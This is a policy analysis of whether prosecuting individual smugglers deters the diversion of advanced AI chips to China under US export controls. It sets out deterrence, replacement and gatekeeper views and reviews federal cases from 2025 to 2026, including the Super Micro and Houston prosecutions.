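# Can prosecuting individual smugglers deter large-scale evasion of AI chip export controls?

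## How AI chip controls work and how they are evaded

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before sending its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or servers containing them, to China. These rules are called compute controls, after the computing power ("compute") that developers need to train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Some sellers evade the controls through diversion, which means moving a controlled good to a buyer or country for which BIS has granted no licence, usually after a sale that looked lawful. The people who arrange this, called diverters, include brokers, resellers, company insiders and the owners of front companies, which are firms that exist to hide the real buyer.

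Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged a growing number of people accused of diverting AI chips, in cases that involve few defendants but large sums. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concerns a single business owner. In the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accuse three men of steering a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

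Prosecuting smugglers may only change who diverts the chips, rather than reduce diversion, because the profits are so high. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the head of a firm that monitors unofficial chip markets as saying, "The money is just too good." If prosecution works anyway, the government can protect the controls with a modest number of agents and lawyers. Otherwise, it should focus elsewhere, such as on the companies that make and ship the servers. China's government rejects the controls altogether as an abuse of the idea of national security, but whether they are wise policy is a separate question from whether prosecutions make them effective.

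### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first compute controls on 7 October 2022 to keep China from using advanced chips for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. It widened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2023 package kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes in it.

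In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, in a new rule that also restricts remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) finds that the long-term trend has been towards more control, "albeit in fits and starts".

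Exporters can apply for a licence to send advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most of these applications with a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips, which includes Nvidia's H200 and anything weaker, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must fall below limits on the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory and on its total processing performance, which is the number of calculations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. Applicants must also meet conditions such as having the goods tested by an independent American laboratory and shipping no more than half as much to China and Macau as to American customers. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so an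 H200 sent to China from a warehouse in a third country still faces the presumption of denial.

This change matters for deterrence because it changes which sales are crimes. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that on the same day prosecutors announced charges over smuggled chips, including the H200, President Trump signalled that approved Chinese customers could buy that chip. A lawful route may draw some customers away from diverters, but it doesn't help buyers who want a stronger chip or whom BIS would never approve.

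Other controls apply to the customer rather than the destination. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. BIS also keeps the Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. It planned to extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) postponed this until 10 January 2027. Until then, the list does not cover a subsidiary merely because a listed company owns it.

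### From chip maker to data centre

Many companies handle an advanced AI chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia, the American company whose products are involved in most of these cases, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Contract factories make the GPUs, and other firms package and test them. A server maker builds them into servers, which it sells to data centre operators directly or through distributors and resellers. Freight forwarders arrange shipping across borders. The operator then runs its own work on the servers or rents them out.

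Smugglers need the cooperation, knowing or unknowing, of some of these lawful firms, which act as gatekeepers because they can refuse. In a March 2026 case, prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false papers that named buyers in Thailand. Gerut reports that a company's compliance controls stopped that order and a second one for 500 servers. Nvidia says it does not service or support diverted systems, which presumably makes them less attractive. However, Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the volume of the alleged trade suggests that many buyers manage without its support.

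The controls are weakest after the first sale. Once a server reaches a country where the buyer needs no licence, the seller learns what happens to it mainly from the customer's documents and occasional inspections. An end-use check is an official inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

### How diversion usually works, and who takes part

Prosecutors in the $2.5 billion case describe a route that recurs, with variations, in other cases. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from an American manufacturer as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them and sent them to China. False records named the Southeast Asian company as the end user throughout, and the defendants allegedly showed auditors dummy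 servers. A third country that goods pass through on the way to a forbidden destination is called a transit country.

In a second pattern, the deception begins inside the United States. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) describes purchasers who allegedly claimed that GPUs were for American customers, or for countries to which exports need no licence, while the export papers listed the GPUs as generic computer parts.

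Court papers show five or six jobs in these schemes. Someone supplies the money; a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025 had, with his company, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. A broker connects the Chinese customer with a seller and coordinates the deal; prosecutors in the $2.5 billion case call one defendant a "fixer". A front company places the order. An insider at the manufacturer can help get it approved; in the same case, the alleged insiders were a co-founder of the server maker, who has pleaded not guilty, and a general manager in its Taiwan office. A forwarder stores, repacks and ships the goods. Indictments often leave the final buyer unnamed.

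These people face different risks of arrest. An insider with a house in California is easier to arrest than a financier or final buyer in China, and one of the three men in the March 2026 indictment was still a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed it. Some are also harder to replace than others. Almost anyone can register a front company, but few people can influence which orders a large server maker accepts.

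### What the law can do to a person and to a firm

Prosecutors rely mainly on two statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for breaking export rules, in the U.S. Code section titled *Penalties*. An older section, *Smuggling goods from the United States*, sets the penalties for illegal exports generally. Prosecutors often add conspiracy charges. The maximum penalties are as follows.

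| Measure | Against a person | Against a firm | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful breach of the 2018 Act | 20 years in prison, $1 million fine | $1 million fine | Federal court |
| Smuggling from the United States | 10 years in prison, a fine | A fine | Federal court |
| Conspiracy to smuggle or to defraud the government | 5 years in prison for each count | A fine | Federal court |
| Forfeiture after conviction under the 2018 Act | Proceeds, the goods, and property used in the offence | The same | Federal court |
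| Civil penalty, for each violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | The same | Commerce Department |
| Loss of the right to export | Up to 10 years after a conviction | The same, and it can extend to related companies | Commerce Department |

The civil penalty figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's inflation adjustment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

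The two statutes determine whom prosecutors can charge. The smuggling statute covers anyone who buys, sells, conceals or helps to move goods before export, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. This includes the American buyer and the warehouse owner. The 2018 Act also covers people who finance, store, transport or forward goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. On paper, that includes the financier in China and the forwarder in Hong Kong.

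Criminal punishment under the 2018 Act requires that the offender acted wilfully. Civil penalties do not, so the Commerce Department can fine a firm that was only careless. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, over shipments worth $126 million. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, considers the maximum penalties too low, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

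His complaint is easier to understand for the criminal fine, since $1 million is about 0.2% of the $510 million in servers that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025. Forfeiture can go further by taking the proceeds themselves, and courts can sometimes tie a fine to the gain. The Texas company that pleaded guilty faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain from the offence, according to the Department of Justice. All of these are maximums, and a judge may impose far less.

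Losing export rights may do more harm than a fine to a company that depends on shipping goods. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order, which takes effect quickly to prevent an imminent violation and requires no conviction. Being placed on the Entity List does similar harm to a foreign firm. Both measures reach companies whose owners never enter the United States, though neither puts anyone in prison.

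### Who enforces the rules

BIS decides on licences and imposes the civil penalties. Agents in its Office of Export Enforcement may carry firearms, issue subpoenas, work undercover, make arrests and carry out end-use checks. The FBI's counterintelligence division and Homeland Security Investigations investigate many of the same cases, as did the criminal investigators of the Defense Department's inspector general in the $300 million case. None of these bodies can bring criminal prosecutions, which are the job of the Justice Department's National Security Division and the local US attorneys.

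The Departments of Justice and Commerce set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in 2023 to coordinate their enforcement of export controls, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. It began in 12 metropolitan regions and included the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement and Prosecution Is Aim of New Strike Force*. Besides pursuing individuals, its agencies have issued denial orders against 29 businesses, including freight forwarders, according to the same firm's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands*. After the change of administration in 2025, the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’* predicted that this kind of enforcement would continue, unlike some other Biden-era priorities.

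BIS has a small staff for the task. The administration has asked Congress for 1,077 positions in fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce. Most investigations take years, so cases that agents open now may not produce charges until the chips involved are out of date.

### What an arrest can and cannot achieve

Criminologists distinguish several effects that are often lumped together as "deterrence." General deterrence is the reduction in offending by other people who see or expect punishment. For example, a reseller in Singapore might read about the March 2026 indictment and turn down a suspicious order for 200 servers, and no court record would show it.

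How strongly people react to the threat of punishment depends on its certainty (how likely an offender is to be caught) and its severity (how heavy the punishment is). If Congress raised the maximum sentence for chip diversion from 20 years to 40 but gave BIS no new inspectors, severity would increase but certainty would not. Offenders respond to the certainty and severity they perceive. One defendant in the Thailand case allegedly assured his partner, in a text message now in the court file, that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

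Incapacitation prevents crime by imprisoning offenders or shutting them out of the trade. Replacement offsets this when new or remaining offenders take over the business. If an arrested broker's Chinese customers find another broker by the following month, they have lost only a few weeks and whatever stock the agents seized. Displacement moves the offending to another route, place or method. When officials watch Malaysia more closely, a diverter may ship through another transit country, or the Chinese customer may rent chips abroad instead of importing them. BIS evidently takes displacement seriously, since its November 2026 rule covers remote access and adds licence requirements for five more countries on the ground that they carry a risk of diversion.

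Prosecution also affects the price of smuggled chips, because smugglers who fear arrest ask for extra payment to cover the risk. Prosecution could therefore reduce diversion even if no smuggler quits, if some buyers in China won't pay the higher price.

One arrest can do well on some of these counts and badly on others. Suppose agents arrest a sales executive who has been approving false orders at a server maker. The arrest incapacitates the executive, who loses both liberty and job. The executive is also hard to replace, because the buyers need someone with the same authority, and colleagues with good salaries to lose may well be frightened off. But the buyers can turn to a reseller of another manufacturer's servers, in which case they lose little. If agents instead arrest the owner of a front company, the owner may serve just as long a sentence, but the broker registers a new company within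 days.

The usual measures of enforcement, arrests and seizures, are hard to interpret because they rise both when agents work harder and when diverters ship more.

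## Three views of what prosecutions can do

Counts of arrests and seizures are weak evidence of whether prosecution deters smuggling, so people who follow the chip trade argue about it largely from their assumptions about the typical smuggler. Officials at the Justice Department and BIS describe someone with a business to lose, whom the threat of prison can deter. Several analysts and lawyers describe a middleman whom others soon replace because the trade is so lucrative. Researchers at some Washington policy institutes would rather focus on the companies that sell the servers and on the chips themselves. These are the deterrence, replacement and gatekeeper views, and many people hold parts of more than one.

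### The deterrence view

Officials make the case for deterrence in pieces, in press releases and in testimony to Congress. Assembled into steps, it runs like this:

1. People who divert AI chips on a large scale are business people with companies, homes and reputations, so they have a lot to lose from a conviction.
2. Large orders leave records, such as purchase orders, bank transfers and shipping papers, from which agents can reconstruct a scheme.
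3. Each arrest makes later arrests easier, because some defendants give evidence against others in return for shorter sentences.
4. News of the cases alarms the compliance departments of lawful firms, which then turn away doubtful customers.
5. Prosecutions therefore prevent far more diversion than the shipments that agents seize.

Prosecutors talk more about punishment and national security than about deterrence. John Eisenberg, head of the US Department of Justice's National Security Division, promises "serious consequences" for violators in the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* and speaks of disrupting "black markets" in its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The deterrent argument comes from prosecutors' belief that the defendants act for money. In the department's announcement of the arrest in the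 $300 million case, Bill Essayli, a senior federal prosecutor in California, said his office would pursue those who endanger national security "for profit". Someone who smuggles for profit should stop if the expected penalty rises far enough, whereas an intelligence officer acting on orders might not.

Some purchases are odd enough to attract attention. Prosecutors in Florida accuse several men of exporting GPUs through a property company. The US attorney there, Gregory Kehoe, asked, "What in heaven's name, is a realty company from Tampa doing" in that trade, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. A front that presents itself as a cloud-computing provider looks much more like an ordinary customer. Public cases probably overrepresent clumsy fronts, because agents notice those first.

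A defendant who cooperates could lead prosecutors to others in a smuggling network. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, agreed to help the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. When prosecutors made his plea public that December, US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said his office would find "each and every person or business" illegally exporting such technology, Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* reported. How much defendants can help depends on what they know. The owner of a front company can probably identify the broker who arranged the orders, but may never have learned who financed them.

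Officials talk mostly about lawful firms. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) said that too many companies once saw export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had changed "dramatically". BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Those totals measure BIS's enforcement effort, but they don't measure whether companies have become more careful. The largest penalties he listed were against a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, a maker of chip-design software and the engineering group Bosch, so they are evidence about established companies that broke the rules, and only indirectly about the brokers and front-company owners whom prosecutors arrest.

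Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, similarly argued that penalties "send a powerful message" to companies to set up effective compliance programmes in advance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*. David Rybicki of the law firm K&L Gates told Gerut that a thorough compliance review is now "totally essential" for companies in the sector. Rybicki may be right, but he helps lead the firm's white-collar defence practice, which gains clients when companies worry about prosecution.

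BIS's enforcement chief doubts that the current threat of enforcement is strong enough. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that his office concentrates on areas where enforcement is "likely to maximize deterrence", but that violators "exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities". He also confirmed that chips were being smuggled, according to IANS's *Hill hearing chip smuggling is going on* (2026). If he is right that violators ship more when few agents are watching, they respond to the odds of capture, and those odds are currently too low to stop many of them.

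Peters and Kessler both want more staff. Kessler asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and thinks it should be "orders of magnitude larger". Peters supported his complaint about civil penalties by pointing out that violators of the arms export rules can face about $1.2 million per transaction. That comparison matters only for sales below about $600,000, because the existing maximum for larger sales already exceeds $1.2 million.

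Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, which is a reason to avoid diversion that does not depend on the courts. Its spokesperson told Gerut that unlawful diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. But Nvidia has not been a reliable judge of the problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Jack Burnham recalls in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). Burnham studies China at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

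### The replacement view

The opposing argument concerns the market more than the people in it:

1. The controls make advanced chips scarce in China, where buyers want them badly enough to pay smugglers for the risk.
2. Brokers are easy to find and front companies are cheap to set up, whereas an investigation takes years.
3. An arrest leaves the Chinese customers and their money in place.
4. Arrests therefore change who smuggles chips, and by what route, but not how many chips arrive.

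Greg Thomas, the market monitor who finds the money "just too good", told Gerut that export controls have made advanced chips artificially scarce and so almost irresistible to smugglers. His firm, ChainSentry, sells surveillance of unofficial semiconductor markets, so it stands to gain if manufacturers doubt that the government can stop the trade. Brian Burke, a litigator and board adviser with expertise in China, said smuggling always seems to happen, however strict the controls. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) quotes Leland Miller, of a commission that advises Congress on China, on the "enormous desperation" for advanced chips among Chinese technology companies.

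These three agree about demand, but none concludes that arrests are useless. Thomas blames the semiconductor industry's compliance culture, and Miller's commission has recommended merging several agencies into a stronger enforcement body.

The most useful numbers for the replacement view come from Grunewald and Fist (2025), who favour the gatekeeper view. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. They estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also calculate that smugglers can probably spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations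 as BIS can spend on enforcing the chip controls.

That ratio overstates the imbalance, because it compares BIS's budget with what smugglers could spend, and most of them presumably keep much of the profit. It is also out of date, since BIS had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024 and Kessler puts the figure for fiscal year 2026 at $122 million. Even so, a broker with a $100 million order can easily afford to set up a company under a new name.

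Some analysts go further and argue that the networks adapt. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis for the British research group BISI, Kozlowskyj (2026) describes a "well-organised and adaptive ecosystem" and expects it to move into new countries. An essay on the policy website Republic of Agora (2024) compares enforcement to whack-a-mole, saying that smuggling networks "surface momentarily, vanish, and reemerge elsewhere as quickly as they can be ...". It proposes letting only screened sellers and logistics firms handle the chips, which again belongs to the gatekeeper view.

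None of this is evidence of replacement in the strict sense, in which someone takes over an arrested diverter's business. Kozlowskyj infers an ecosystem from several cases but describes the two main ones as unrelated. The 2024 estimate covers a period with hardly any prosecutions, since the first conviction for smuggling AI chips came in October 2025. Officials can fairly reply that a flourishing trade in 2024 shows what happens without prosecutions.

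The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because arrests can raise the price of smuggled chips even if someone always replaces the arrested smuggler. Grunewald and Fist found from press reports that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. This seems to conflict with the idea that scarcity lets smugglers charge a large premium for their risk. Smugglers may have seen little risk at the time, in which case prosecutions could have raised the price a lot.

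### The gatekeeper view

Advocates of the gatekeeper view begin from the supply chain, where there are few firms to watch:

1. Nearly all diverted AI chips come from Nvidia and pass through a small number of server makers, while almost anyone can become a diverter.
2. Those firms could learn much more about their customers than BIS can, but the law gives them little reason to try.
3. An AI chip is a computer, so it can help to prove where it is.
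4. A check at the time of sale can keep a chip out of China, whereas a prosecution usually begins after the chip has arrived.
5. Agents and money therefore achieve more when the government directs them at firms and chips than at individual smugglers.

Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, and wrote in June 2025 that every known case of AI chip smuggling had involved its products. They argue that "a few key companies could make a substantial difference", because Nvidia can set conditions for the firms that build and distribute its servers and refuse to supply those that don't comply. Nvidia can afford to do this, since it earned $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 500 times BIS's enforcement budget, and demand is strong enough for it to redirect doubtful sales to American customers.

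Nvidia and its partners have had little legal reason to do this. BIS can fine a careless firm, but Grunewald and Fist note that it is reportedly reluctant to do so without proof that the firm knew of the violation. They think the rules create an incentive "to know as little as possible" about who ends up with the chips. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, writes that American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks on buyers. Burnham, writing for FDD after the $2.5 billion indictment, calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing" in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

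Burnham's main proposal is that Congress require more scrutiny of customers before a shipment reaches customs. He writes in CyberScoop that controls should be stronger "at the factory floor rather than the airport gate". The controls apply when a chip leaves the country, so Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy advanced chips there without a licence. Prosecutors must then wait for an illegal export, and often charge smugglers only with evading customs.

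Later reporting supports his concern. In November 2026 a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those deals may well be lawful, in which case prosecutors could not charge anyone over them.

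Other proposals concern the chips. Grunewald and Fist want designers to add location verification, which provides technical evidence of a chip's approximate location, and want companies to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise recommends that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips and use geolocation, much as they would track nuclear weapons materials. But its main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which have far less money than China's technology industry and far fewer contacts in the chip trade.

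Grunewald and Fist themselves think the voluntary steps companies have taken so far, such as verifying addresses and forbidding resale by contract, are unlikely to reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. The gatekeeper view therefore depends on Nvidia being willing to police companies several steps down the supply chain and to lose some sales by doing so.

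Advocates of this view still want prosecutions, and disagree with officials mostly about how to spend additional money. Burnham thinks that chip smuggling must remain a priority for the police, and warned the administration not to drop cases in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing. Grunewald and Fist want the government to pay whistleblowers, which would also help agents catch individuals. The awards would be modelled on a securities-fraud programme that pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, blames "chronic underresourcing" at BIS, according to a separate CyberScoop article. Representative Bill Huizenga praised every case that BIS brings against smugglers while promoting his Chip Security Act, which aims to keep exported chips from being smuggled, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman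 Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*.

### Where the views part

The effect of prosecutions depends largely on how often agents catch diverters and what diverters do when they fear capture. The deterrence view requires them to turn down work. Gerut reports that one defendant in the Thailand case allegedly told his partner to delete every mention of China from a message because it would "draw attention from US government". He apparently saw the risk and hid the plan. People who saw the same risk and gave up would leave no messages for prosecutors to quote, so court files cannot show which response is more common.

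How much an arrest achieves depends on how long buyers take to replace the smuggler. Even a short delay hurts a chip buyer more than it would hurt a buyer of goods that keep their value, because newer chips soon outperform the ones on order.

The reach of American law also matters. Grunewald and Fist accept that BIS can effectively stop or penalise diversion when the violator has a presence in the United States, but say that this is harder abroad. If the most important participants live in China, prosecutors will keep convicting less important ones. The deterrence view holds only if most large schemes depend on somebody the United States can arrest or extradite, such as an executive who approves orders.

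Officials and gatekeeper advocates both expect companies to respond to penalties, and Kessler's evidence concerns companies. A large firm has assets to lose and cannot close and reopen under a new name. But a profitable firm may go back to treating fines as a cost of doing business, whereas an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. If managers fear arrest more than their companies fear fines, prosecuting individuals may be the best way to change how companies behave.

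The remaining disagreement is whether prevention can work without the fear of punishment. Grunewald and Fist expect small foreign distributors to report their sales because failing to report would bring "hefty penalties". Location checks may also need penalties to work. When a chip stops verifying its location, BIS learns that something is wrong, but by then the chip may already be in China, and a diverter who expects to lose only the next order may think the sale worthwhile.

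## The American prosecutions since 2025

Federal prosecutors have charged sixteen people in at least six criminal cases over diverted AI chips since the start of 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the alleged "fixer" in the $2.5 billion case, pleaded guilty a year later. Prosecutors' claims about the other defendants are allegations.

Someone considering diverting chips would want to know from these cases how long each scheme ran before an arrest and what punishment followed. In the table, the time in brackets runs from the start of the alleged conduct to the first arrest or, in the Thailand case, to the charges. A dash marks an uncertain detail.

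| Case | Alleged value | Allegedly reached China | Alleged conduct | Arrest or charge | First known obstacle | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles area | Tens of millions of dollars | — | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 (34 months) | — | Two people charged |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempts | —, but agents seized over $50 million in the wider operation | October 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 (7 months) | BIS seized a shipment, February 2025 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; he faced up to 10 years |
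| Gong and Yuan, Houston | — | — | From November 2023 | November and December 2025 (25 months) | Undercover agent at a warehouse | Both pleaded not guilty; judge delayed the trial |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | About $3.9 million received from China | 400 GPUs | 2023 to 2025 | November 2025 (about 2 years) | Agents stopped two consignments | Four people charged |
| Thailand orders | $170 million for the first order | Nothing from the two orders | From October 2023 | March 2026 (29 months) | Supplier's compliance checks | Three people charged |
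| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | From about October 2023 | March 2026 (29 months) | Manufacturer's holds and audits | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty; Chang at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles area | Over $300 million | Over $300 million | — | October 2026 | — | Greg Lui charged |

The Super Micro case accounts for about four-fifths of the money in the table. But its $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian buyer ordered. Prosecutors have given a figure only for the goods that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, which they value at $510 million.

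Most of the other cases concern small businesses. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with exporting Nvidia GPUs through their company, ALX Solutions. In November prosecutors charged four people in Florida, Alabama and California who allegedly used the Tampa property company as a front. The four allegedly sent GPUs through Malaysia and Thailand, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. In announcing the arrests, the Justice Department said that two of the four shipments took 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China and that agents stopped the other two, which contained newer and more powerful models.

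Greg Lui's case involves the most money of any case against a single person. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. According to the Department of Justice, a senior FBI official said Lui allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. *$300 million smuggling ring sent computer chips to China, DOJ alleges* (Viviani, 2026) calls the operation a ring, but the indictment charges only Lui. One of its three counts is conspiracy, so prosecutors presumably believe other people took part. They may still be free to work with another exporter.

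### The Houston cases

Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. CyberScoop found in court documents that his company, Hao Global, bought them while pretending it would resell them lawfully in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas. Some of the money came from a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Hsu seems to have contributed mainly an American company that suppliers would sell to.

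Agents moved faster against Hsu than against anyone else in the table. In February 2025 BIS seized a shipment in Atlanta whose papers misdescribed the goods, and agents arrested Hsu in May. They seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs over the whole investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper. That is about a third of the $160 million, if all the seized chips were part of Hsu's deals.

Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, but the public learned of it only on 8 December. In between, agents arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, seven weeks after the plea. They also arrested Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, during that period.

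That timing fits the officials' argument that one arrest leads to the next, since Hsu had agreed to help the authorities. But agents had other leads too. An undercover agent had watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse managed by Gong's company put an invented brand name on Nvidia GPUs. The Department of Justice also alleges that Gong and Yuan conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, so Hsu may have known little about Gong or Yuan.

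Hsu was free on bond awaiting sentencing, which the court had scheduled for 18 February 2026. Judges often postpone sentencing for defendants who are still helping prosecutors, so that was only the earliest date on which the court might have set his prison time for smuggling $160 million worth of chips.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. President Trump's remarks about allowing H200 sales to China have complicated their trial, because many of the chips in the case were H200s. Judge Kenneth Hoyt later ordered the Justice Department to hand over non-public White House communications about China policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* says the order in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team. In June 2026 Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge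 in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The demand concerned which records the defence could see and would not have barred prosecutors from using any of their own evidence.

Prosecutors may still have trouble persuading a jury. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that they might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks did not change the policy in force at the time. Elly Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, told CyberScoop that the department must prosecute breaches of the law as it stood, even if the White House later loosens the rules.

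Rostoum is right about the law, but a smuggler weighing the risk may care more about the politics. When an investigation takes two years, the smuggler can hope that the government will legalise the product before the trial and that jurors will then take the offence less seriously.

### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro defendants had a lot to lose. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, in 1993 and was a senior vice-president and board member when agents arrested him. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside contractor. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants directed the Southeast Asian buyer, "Company-1", in placing its orders. The servers that allegedly went to China between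 late April and mid-May 2025 made up about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over two years.

As Company-1 bought more servers, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors believe that Liaw and Chang took steps to lift the holds and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. They also allege that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for the servers it was buying.

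The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers for an audit in August 2025, and some of the dummies were used again that December for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies. Sun then allegedly lied to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

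It is unclear how much the inspection helped. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California three months later, on 19 March 2026, so the officer may have realised the dummies were fake. It is equally possible that agents were already investigating and used the visit to gather evidence. Chang had still not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

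Sun first pleaded not guilty. The court docket shows that he changed his plea on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, although some reports say November. He pleaded guilty to four counts, one more than in the March indictment. The additional count appears to be conspiracy to obstruct justice.

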